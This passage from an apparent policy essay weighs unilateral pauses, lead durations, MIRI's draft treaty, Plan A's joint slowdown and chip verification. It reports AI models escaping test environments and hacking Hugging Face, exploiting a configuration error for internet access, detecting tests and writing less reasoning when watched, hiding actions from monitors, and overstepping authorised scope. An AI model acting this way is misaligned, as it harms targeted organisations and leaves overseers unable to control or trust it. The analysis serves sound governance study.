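A milder version allows useful AI but rules out the most dangerous kind. Carlsmith cites a proposal by Anthony Aguirre to forgo systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. This would require smaller sacrifices, so governments might keep to it for longer. Carlsmith supposes that the sacrifices would still be larger than the proposal's supporters hope, and he doesn't think tool AI works as a permanent arrangement. Somebody will want to combine the three properties as long as doing so remains profitable.

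The other way is for enhanced or emulated humans to stay capable enough to check each new generation of AI, with AI development going no faster than they can follow. This still requires a limit on AI capability, but the limit rises as the people improve, and they have to keep improving for as long as AI does. Carlsmith mentions a version in which the enhanced people never go back to ordinary AI. They create emulations, which study how to raise their own intelligence while keeping their values intact.

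At that point each generation of minds is designing a more capable successor and has to judge whether it will still want the right things, without being able to test it fully. Unenhanced people could not check that judgment. They would be deferring to their descendants instead of to AI, which many would find much more acceptable, but the alignment problem would remain.

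## One developer stops while its rivals continue

A freeze on AI development needs the agreement of everyone who can build advanced AI, but a single company can refuse to defer to AI on alignment without asking anyone. Because its rivals continue, its refusal matters only until one of them overtakes it, and then that rival decides whether to defer.

The company can stop raising the capability of its AIs, or it can keep training better ones while people check the work. In principle it could keep doing this up to the maximum controllable capability (Max-C), the most capable AI that control can handle. But Greenblatt and his co-author, in their draft roadmap for AI companies, expect human understanding to become the limit before then. Past some point a more capable AI would add little research, because the company would have to hold it back until people understood its results well enough to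 trust them. A rival that has stopped checking doesn't have to wait. A company that refuses to defer will therefore probably fall behind once its rivals defer, even if it keeps scaling, and it will fall behind sooner if it stops.

### What happens as the lead runs out

Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous system in January and its nearest rival would build one in July. If the leader stops, it delays the arrival of such systems by at most its six-month lead. A company in third place would not delay their arrival by stopping, although it would remove one possible source of an accident.

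The lead may also run out faster than it seems. A lead of L months, measured at the speed rivals work today, lasts only L / s months if they start working s times as fast. At three times the speed, a six-month lead lasts two months. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that s is likely to rise because a rival whose AIs can do all of its research can run thousands of copies around the clock, and so do several months' work while a competitor pauses for one. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. That doesn't mean its research goes three times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power and experiments.

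When a rival releases a better model, a developer that is holding back begins to lose customers, investors and some of its best researchers. Rodriguez expects these losses to start in the first weeks of holding back. They also weaken the company's safety research, which needs money, people and computing power. Its researchers would be studying its own older models while the new leader's systems mattered most.

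By then, the company can keep its promise never to defer, but this won't affect whether other developers defer. The new leader may be more or less careful, but nearly all the danger facing the company that stopped has become outside risk.

A stop slows everyone down if the rivals depend on the leader's work. Greenblatt and his co-author describe a case in which American companies coordinate well but have poor security, and China's progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. Slowing down early would have almost no downside in that case, because China would have less to steal. This helps a company acting alone only if its domestic rivals also hold back or depend on copying it.

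### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Citing Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

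Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a company could pause development and keep its lead, because it measures how long a single model stays on top, and companies often replace their own models. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models includes OpenAI's o3 and then o3-pro, so o3's time at the top ended while OpenAI was still ahead. Counting by company would give longer leads.

Small differences can also change who leads. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 with a score of about 144.6 against 142.7, and Epoch's margins of error for the two overlap. A company two points behind has lost first place on the chart but hardly any of its influence over what happens next. The index also covers released models, and outsiders may never have tested the companies' best systems, so the order inside the laboratories could differ from the public one. Test scores also don't measure each company's computing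 power, which affects how quickly it could catch up.

The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged closed ones by about four months since January 2026. These gaps would matter if all the American companies stopped together. If only one stopped, its nearest rival would be another American company, and its lead would probably be between a few weeks and a few months. The roadmap's assumption of one to twelve months includes that range, but its upper end looks high on present evidence.

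### Giving up the race on purpose

Greenblatt and his co-author list a deliberate unilateral stop, which they call "self immolation", among the options for a responsible leader. The company stops scaling, moves all its resources into safety research and preparation for a handoff, and accepts that rivals will pass it. It then gives its methods to whichever company defers to AI. This might make the other company's decision to defer less dangerous, but it doesn't prevent it.

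The company's alignment researchers would gain computing power and colleagues from capabilities work, and they could continue their research after rivals caught up. A public stop would also be a more credible warning than one from a company that keeps building AI, because the company would be giving something up.

The main doubt is whether rivals would use the methods. Greenblatt and his co-author think it plausible that competitors would fail to apply them successfully. They expect competitors to adopt an alignment solution if it takes few extra resources, but they expect companies that are racing hard to leave it out if the overhead stays high. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing used to run the monitored systems. OpenAI accepted that overhead after its own agents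 had hacked another company. A rival that hasn't had such an incident may be less willing to accept it on someone else's advice.

The methods might also fail on more capable systems, and a company that has stopped scaling could test them only on its own models unless its rivals gave it access to theirs. The company could still contribute a great deal if solving the problem mostly takes ideas that carry over from one system to the next.

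Greenblatt and his co-author also warn companies against relying too readily on the argument that rivals wouldn't listen, because it conveniently justifies staying in the race. They find it quite plausible that, in hindsight, self-immolation will have been obviously right. They compare it to refusing to take part in the Holocaust, which was right even though the regime would have replaced anyone who refused. Someone who accepts this view may think a company should stop even if stopping doesn't reduce the risk. Comparing added risk can't settle that disagreement, because it measures only the probability of catastrophe.

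They doubt that a company would stop while its rivals continue, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead. Redwood Research avoids this difficulty in its plan for a responsible developer by imagining a company, "Magma", whose only objective is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AIs or people. Real AI companies also have investors and customers to satisfy.

### The company pauses of 2026

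Companies stopped some of their work for days or weeks in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused all runs in its research clusters in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It checked these runs one at a time before letting them resume.

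On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a longer list of measures. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI attributed these measures to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own risk framework. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research, but it continued smaller training runs and work on customer products.

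According to Rodriguez, the hold on the largest run lasted a few weeks, and OpenAI then released Astra. Safety testers had found that around half the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading what it wrote. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The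 pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A day before that announcement, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

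In late September OpenAI also withheld a finished update, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes the model released after these two pauses as OpenAI's first public system with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

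Anthropic also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). At the end of July, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

Release dates give little sign that OpenAI's rivals slowed down because it did. By the end of November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had released two new Gemini 4 models. The newsletter writer Zvi reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind it on Artificial Analysis's index, with Google's larger new model one point further back. OpenAI had evidently stayed close to its leading rivals. But release dates would hardly show a two-week delay, and Anthropic's own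 pause makes it harder to tell what effect OpenAI's had.

There is slightly more evidence about signalling. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its progress, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations names the essay as the immediate cause of the alarm and puts the Hugging Face hack first among the events behind it. On his account, the hack and the essay did more to change the debate than OpenAI's two-week pause did. He also describes competing incentives that could make an actual slowdown unlikely. A permanent stop would send a much stronger signal, so this evidence doesn't rule out that it could persuade other companies.

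### From a few weeks to a lasting refusal

The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most important training at short notice, bear the cost and stay competitive. They are weaker evidence that it could keep refusing while rivals moved ahead, because both of OpenAI's full halts were much shorter than the seven weeks a typical model spends at the top of Epoch's index. Rivals had little time to exploit the halts, and OpenAI's customers still had its existing products.

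The reasons for stopping also differed from the reasons for never deferring. A company can block internet access, patch a flaw and then show that the repair works. No comparable repair would end a refusal to defer that was meant to be permanent. If the company objects only because it can't yet tell whether its AIs are scheming, better evidence could end the refusal, but getting that evidence might take years. Astra's release suggests that OpenAI will go ahead without it when the immediate security problems seem manageable.

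OpenAI also used the pauses to give AI more of the safety work. Its agents tested the repaired environments, and in August the company said it expected "models to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". People can still check much of that work, so this isn't full deference. But a company that intends never to defer would have to keep enough human experts to check it, and a pause in training doesn't by itself provide them.

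Companies have also made their written commitments depend on what rivals do. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as Rodriguez recounts. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

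There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic committing to pause only when it has a large lead. A company without a lead can't delay the frontier by stopping, and it may lose influence to a less careful rival. With a large lead, a pause would delay the frontier with less risk of losing that influence. But a promise never to defer to AI on alignment would also have to hold when the company was level with its rivals or behind them, and Anthropic has withdrawn its commitment to pause in those cases.

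## A verified slowdown or pause by all leading developers

A company level with its rivals has little reason to stop alone, but it might stop if it could be sure they had stopped too. Only an agreement among all the leading developers, or among the governments that regulate them, could give it that assurance.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual view of the problem as a game between two countries that could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country is better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view, partly because they think it understates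 the danger to the winner. But even a government that accepts it has a reason to want inspections. If each country would notice the other racing and quickly follow, neither could keep the payoff of 4 for long, so the choice would in effect be between both holding back, for 3 each, and both racing, for 2 each.

Two groups have worked out in detail what such an agreement might look like. One wants to stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The other wants AI to keep advancing slowly, under joint supervision, for about ten years.

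### The MIRI agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for governments that want to prevent superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group of Yudkowsky and Soares. Under the draft, the United States and China lead a coalition and run its executive council, and they can add other countries to the council. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join the coalition. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they estimate that somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

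The draft limits training by the number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover a run of that size. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

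Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. The rule therefore works well against forbidden runs, but a small group could still secretly carry out a run that it should have registered.

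To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would find the world's existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues don't think tracking only newly made chips would be enough, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration, because each power would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might show whether their owners were training new models or only running old ones.

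Limits on chips would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and after about four years a run at the 10^22 threshold could produce a model as capable as a 10^24 run does today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The coalition would therefore ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the limits harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they propose it reluctantly. They think verification is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do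 this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that the permitted training runs used only approved methods.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution. They accept that a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but worry that it might be too short. They prefer an agreement that can last for decades because leaders can always end it early. That reasoning seems right, if incomplete, since renewing an expiring agreement requires everybody's consent again.

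Scher and colleagues also respond to the argument that a short pause would be enough because AI could automate alignment research. They grant that this might work if a company had a detailed plan and acted far more cautiously than companies do now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that the first AGIs may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and that building more capable ones makes a catastrophe more likely. The AGIs would also have to be either already aligned or controlled well enough that people could get useful work from them anyway. Scher and colleagues consider each of these unlikely on its face and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

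They only sketch these arguments. The argument about capability counts against any plan that expects quick results. The doubts about alignment and control count most against deferring, because nobody checks the work. People who check AI research carefully might still get useful research from a system they don't fully trust.

Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that the coalition must act before anyone trains an AI able to do much of the work of AI development. After that, it would have to restrict how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive rules. If OpenAI's "high" rating of GPT-6.2 Astra for AI self-improvement is accurate, governments adopting the draft today would probably need some of those rules from the start.

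### The joint slowdown in Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of *AI 2040*, depends on the United States and China reaching a deal in 2029. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

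The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but speaks only for himself, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Each government would have to assume that the other will cheat if it can. They would start with the supply of new chips, which is easier to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers and post inspectors to make sure they do. Chips already in use would be slightly harder to find. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

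They then move the chips into licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. Once it works, both countries set a limit on AI capability and raise it together. The existing companies keep training and selling models inside the whitesites. In the mid-2030s both countries stop raising the limit at about the level of the best human experts, where people should still be able to control the AIs. Those AIs work on alignment until people hand them some powers of government around 2040.

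Plan A treats algorithms differently than the MIRI draft does. All AI research becomes public, so a company gains much less by discovering a better method, and rivals in other countries can catch up. Regulators also steer developers towards improving their models with larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. To discourage either country from leaving the agreement, each keeps its newest computers where the other could destroy them, which *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

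| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No new training above 10^24 FLOP | A shared limit that rises to about the level of top human experts |
| Chips | Monitored sites, with at most 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere | Joint control of supply, with audited data centres |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Public, with pressure to improve models through scale instead |
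| Other countries | As many as possible join, and sanctions or stronger measures await those that build superintelligence | They join mostly as observers |
| Length | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades | About a decade |

The two groups disagree about how much other countries matter. Alexander describes their participation as a nice gesture that Plan A doesn't strictly need, since none of them could do much with AI. Scher and colleagues expect one of them to catch up within a couple of years if nobody stops it. Control over the chip supply would explain part of the difference. A third country that can buy advanced chips only through the two powers could hardly catch up, at least while frontier training still takes enormous numbers of chips.

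### What limits the length

*AI 2040* limits its proposed slowdown to about a decade because it expects several dangers to grow as the slowdown continues. Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the biggest of these. He cites nuclear agreements as precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range weapons under a succession of treaties for decades, but the agreement restricting Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years.

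New START, the last of the Russian treaties, shows how such an arrangement can collapse. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026), Vladimir Putin was reportedly open to an extension, but Donald Trump wanted an agreement that included China, whose arsenal was growing rapidly. The inspections ended before the limits did, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set to Expire* reports that Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, would not recommend an extension without the inspections and data sharing that Russia had stopped. An AI deal could also fail because one side blocked inspections during an unrelated conflict, or because a third country became strong enough that the original partners no longer wanted to be bound.

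Counting the Russian treaties as one arrangement gives two breakdowns in about 56 years, or roughly 3.6 per cent a year. At that rate, a deal has a 31 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years and a 52 per cent chance within twenty. The estimate is extremely crude. It may be too high, since Alexander chose both examples because they ended, or too low, since the signatories of an AI deal would be more tempted to cheat.

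Hidden chips create another time limit. If China conceals the 1.5 per cent of its chips that inspectors can't trace, it could train a dangerous military AI in secret, and the United States could do the same. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. According to one of its writers, the scenario gives the secret Chinese project about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development.

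The reader found it puzzling that the secret project doesn't reach superintelligence until about 2044, when the world is only about a year away from it as the slowdown begins in 2030. The writer answered that progress depends heavily on computing power and that the plan tries to limit how much the project can learn from public research. The project has about 1/200 of the computing power normally used for AI research and takes about 14 times as long, which is consistent with a simple rule that the speed of progress rises with the square root of computing power. The group's own model is more complicated, but the rule shows roughly how sensitive the result is to computing power. Under this rule, if China hid 6 per cent of its chips instead of 1.5, the 14 years would fall to seven, and the secret project would succeed before the slowdown ended.

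A discovery could also shorten the wait. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asks whether a secret project might develop a brain-like design that needs far less computing. The reply is that sudden improvements that work with much less computing than the frontier uses seem to have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring, but the transformer was roughly that kind of improvement, and a secret project would have years to look for another.

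Training also becomes cheaper for everyone. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the cost falls by a factor of three each year, it will cost about $1,700 after ten years, and no inspector could find everyone able to pay that. If the rules slowed the decline to a factor of 1.5 a year, the model would still cost about $1.7 million. Both proposals therefore try to slow progress in algorithms. The longer an agreement is meant to last, the more it depends on slowing that progress.

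Alexander also counts outside risk as a limit on the slowdown, though he says it didn't make it into the scenario's main text. He thinks it would allow a somewhat longer slowdown than the other limits, but still only decades.

The collapse rate seems to matter much more than the risk of outside catastrophes. The made-up risks here are the same as for the freeze during human research, 50 per cent after a collapse and 10 per cent after an orderly end. At a collapse rate of 3.6 per cent a year, possible collapse adds about 1.4 percentage points of risk for each extra year. Outside catastrophes add about 0.09 points, using Carlsmith's figure of 0.1 per cent. Another year is therefore worthwhile only if that year's research lowers the final risk by at least 1.5 percentage points.

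An agreement's design can change these limits. A reader of *AI 2040* suggested dismantling the factories that make advanced chips, which would make the agreement's collapse less dangerous because nobody could resume the race quickly. Scher and colleagues write that under their own draft, which keeps existing chips in use, a country that leaves could build superintelligence fairly soon, whereas without chips or factories it might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips to make the agreement cheaper and easier to accept.

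An *AI 2040* co-author replied that dismantling the factories was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. If the factories were gone and the legal frontier stood still, a secret project with 100,000 chips could eventually pull ahead of everyone. In Plan A the legal frontier keeps moving, so the same project would gain much less.

### Whether slowing AI also slows alignment research

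One objection to slowing AI is that it would also slow alignment research, if that research needs advanced AI to make progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set this out as one of the arguments for racing. Researchers may have to study powerful systems directly, because a result about a weak model may not hold for one that matches or exceeds people in many fields. They may also need powerful systems to help with the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of about human level and use it to align stronger systems, and Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help with oversight. If this is right, delay does little for safety and postpones the benefits of AI.

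Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing would make safety research less likely to succeed. A developer trying to win has to put speed first and accept some loss of safety, which leaves less room for careful development. So a pause should be compared with the research that would actually get done in a race, which could be much less than the available models make possible.

The objection also treats reaching a level of capability as the same as staying there. Suppose a racing company passes through the level of top human experts in three months, while developers under Plan A stay at that level for five years. Researchers under Plan A then have 20 times as long to work with equally capable models. To get as much done, the racing company would have to do alignment research 20 times as fast while also building its next system. The main reason to slow down is to let alignment research get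 ahead of capabilities, and a pause can do this even if it also slows alignment research.

The objection is stronger against the MIRI agreement. Its limits apply before AI can automate AI research, so researchers would have only existing models to help them and, as in any freeze, could not see how stronger systems fail. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest as a condition for lifting the restrictions could fill this gap by testing the methods on somewhat stronger systems one step at a time. Their plan would then start to resemble Plan A with a much longer wait at the start.

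### Objections that Plan A permits too much

Plan A is a slowdown only compared with a race that would produce superintelligence in 2030. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans still do paid work by the mid-2030s. One sceptical reader could not take seriously a world with millions of human-level AIs in which people could still really choose, ten years later, whether to hand over power. By then the AIs would be doing most of the world's work, and switching them off would be extremely expensive.

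Scher and colleagues, writing before Plan A appeared, want to halt much earlier than Plan A would, before anyone creates an AGI able to automate AI research, because they doubt that people could control it. Plan A's safety depends on people being able to control such an AI. Alexander describes AIs kept inside secured data centres with connections too slow for them to copy themselves out. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do, and people search visitors for storage devices. He says none of this would contain a superintelligence, so the plan depends on the ceiling being low enough and on people correctly measuring the AIs' capabilities, some of which a scheming AI would have a reason to hide.

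Other readers objected to the public research. One argued that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, whatever inspectors do about large data centres. This reader wanted penalties for spreading new methods. The same reader disputed the claim that publication removes the incentive to discover them, because companies had published many past breakthroughs, including the transformer. A defender of the plan answered that its regulators do try to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of such progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is right, controlling chips would also control most algorithmic progress, but the remaining 10 per cent could include a method that works on a few hundred chips, and publishing it would make it available to everyone at once.

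Another group would keep some of Plan A but have governments sharply restrict the supply of computing and let algorithms improve, rather than build huge data centres and try to slow algorithms. One supporter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would rely less on regulating research and more on controlling chips, which is easier to verify. It would also give up much of the economic growth that would give the two governments a reason to sign Plan A.

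### Whether inspectors could catch cheating

Inspectors must confirm that the declared data centres do only what their owners claim and that nobody has a large undeclared one. Researchers suggest several largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that workable approaches exist but that some activities face both technical and political barriers. Harack sees the worst political problems in detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons. Both proposals avoid most of that difficulty because they regulate the chips used to train models, and those chips mostly stay in large buildings.

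Focusing on data-centre chips also answers part of the worry about surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that laptops and phones don't contain such chips, and that joining hundreds of ordinary chips together works badly. This holds only while dangerous training needs specialised hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that without limits on research, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't think governments should monitor those. They admit that their own measures, which include tracking researchers, could serve an authoritarian government, but argue that a race would concentrate power much more, since one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

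Verifying limits on algorithms is harder than counting chips. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company publishing a training data set meant to make its AI smoother to use. Some academics feel the model has also become cleverer, though standard tests don't show it. Regulators in several countries then have to decide whether this breaks the rules, while also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and the environment. Many small decisions like this could raise capability faster than the agreement was meant to allow, without inspectors being able to identify a violation.

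Another critic argues that the weak point is the people who read the evidence. An inspector may find computing power missing from the records, but an official must still decide whether it is an accounting mistake or a secret project, and accusing the other side could wreck the deal. In the failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring mostly works, but regulators defer too much to companies, or leaders approve a safety argument because they want to go ahead. The threat to destroy computers may deter a government from openly leaving the deal, but it won't help much if the government has persuaded itself that nothing is wrong.

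### Political support in late 2026

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that good inspections can't settle who gains from the deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to contain China. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has the same problem, since they list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. A shared fear of catastrophe gives both governments a reason to want a deal, but each may still prefer to wait for better terms.

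There are political gaps at home as well. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* welcomed the economic growth in Plan A but compared its politics to "a fairy tale" in which leaders put aside personal interest and greed. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* asked why a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous wouldn't take over the private AI companies, and doubted that the United States could have both a deal with China and privately owned AI companies.

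Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, although tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until experts agreed it was safe and the public supported it. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's coming meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

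Amodei's September call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. That is much less than agreeing to a shared limit on capability. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

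The American government favoured talks but opposed a slowdown. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, it announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The following day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The same day he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

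China has shown more interest in international institutions. Semafor noted that its top diplomat had spoken earlier in the year of speeding up work on a global organisation for AI cooperation. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has also held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. None of this shows that China would let American auditors into its data centres.

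Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, because past arms control developed that way. The incident channel could be a first stage. Later stages would need the American government to accept a limit on its companies, which Trump has so far ruled out.

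## AI as a checked assistant that is never deferred to

Even during a pause or slowdown, people working unaided would probably need too long to do the alignment research, so most plans for using the extra time rely on AI for a large part of the labour. Developers can use AI this way without deferring to it if nobody relies on a result until people have checked it. AIs may write code, run experiments, propose ideas and draft arguments in any quantity, but when developers decide whether the next system is safe, they disregard any work that people can't check.

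A company that accepts unchecked AI work in even one field that matters for safety has moved to partial deference. One developer in a race could adopt the rule against deferring, or all developers could adopt it under an agreement. Either way, the gain depends on how much of alignment research people can check.

### Work that people can check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), follows the alignment researcher Jan Leike in sorting research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, though people may still judge it well. For example, nearly everyone recognises a photograph of a bus, but nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The problem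 is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for instance, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

Experiments with clear outcomes are the easiest part of alignment research to check. If an AI reports that a training method halves the rate of lying on a test, a person can rerun the test. Much of the daily work of alignment research consists of such experiments.

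Formal proofs can be even easier to check, because a small program can verify every step. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, for which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, or fragments of text, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work to read. Nobody has to read them, because once the program accepts the proof, people only need to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted proved.

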